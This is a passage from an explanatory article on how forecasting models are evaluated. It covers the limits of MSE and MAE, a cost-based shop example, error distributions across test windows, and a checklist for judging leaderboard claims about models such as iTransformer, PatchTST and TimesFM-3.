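Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, object to the focus on MSE and MAE. They give a typical results table in which three recent methods have MSEs of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on ETTm1 at 96 steps, and ask what such a small gain means for anyone who uses the forecasts. Besides the usual errors, they want evaluators to measure whether a forecast keeps the data's trend and seasonal pattern, and whether it leads to better decisions.

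The shop example shows why decisions matter. Sales in the four quarters were 26, 39, 57 and 48 units. One model forecast 24, 37, 55 and 48, and suppose another forecast 28, 41, 59 and 48. Both have an MAE of 1.5 and a MASE of 0.5, and any other average of absolute errors would also tie them, because their absolute errors are the same in every quarter. But if the shop orders exactly what the model forecasts, and loses $5 on each missed sale and $1 on each unsold unit, the first model costs it $30 and the second costs it $6.

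Measures of structure are riskier on their own. Suppose a series follows a smooth daily cycle and a forecast has the right shape but runs six hours late. Its seasonal strength is perfect, but its MSE is twice that of a flat line through the average. Measures of structure can mislead as badly as the rank correlation that gave a useless rule a good score in Upadhyay's finance tests. Reporting more measures also gives authors more chances to find one on which their own model wins, unless they choose the measures before running the test.

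Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto also recommend showing how errors vary across test windows. They plot DLinear's best, typical and worst windows for oil temperature in ETTm2 and suggest plotting the full distribution of errors, so that a few windows with outliers stand out. This takes almost no extra work, because evaluators compute these errors anyway. Whether a model was right to smooth over an outlier still depends on what the user needs. The costs of lost sales or power cuts are harder to include in an evaluation, because they differ between users and few public datasets contain them.

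### A checklist for reading a leaderboard claim

- **Does the winner also lead under another averaging formula?** iTransformer's 20% lead in average MSE came almost entirely from one dataset, MotorImagery.
- **Who chose the datasets and horizons?** Each of five models came first on some set of four datasets out of 14.
- **Is the lead larger than chance would produce?** iPatch had the best average rank of six models, but a test found no evidence of any real difference between them.
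- **Did every model get a similar search for its best settings?** PatchTST was behind iTransformer with shared settings and ahead of it after tuning.
- **Did the models receive the same inputs?** Calendar features explained nearly all of iTransformer's 12% lead over PatchTST on Solar.
- **Did all the scores come from the same test code?** A large batch size could discard about a fifth of the ETTh1 test windows at the 336-hour horizon.
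- **Could the model have trained on the test data, or on related series from the same period?** Only 6% of the public datasets in one survey were new to all 22 foundation models.
- **How strong is the best simple baseline?** TimesFM-3 had a 7% lower error than Theta on monthly M4 series, but only 1% lower than an average of three classical methods.
- **Does the benchmark test the series you need to forecast?** One company's rule ranked second on total demand and 23rd of 25 on individual customers.
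- **Does a lower error help with the decision?** On intermittent demand, forecasting zero at every step had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 and would have left a shop without stock.
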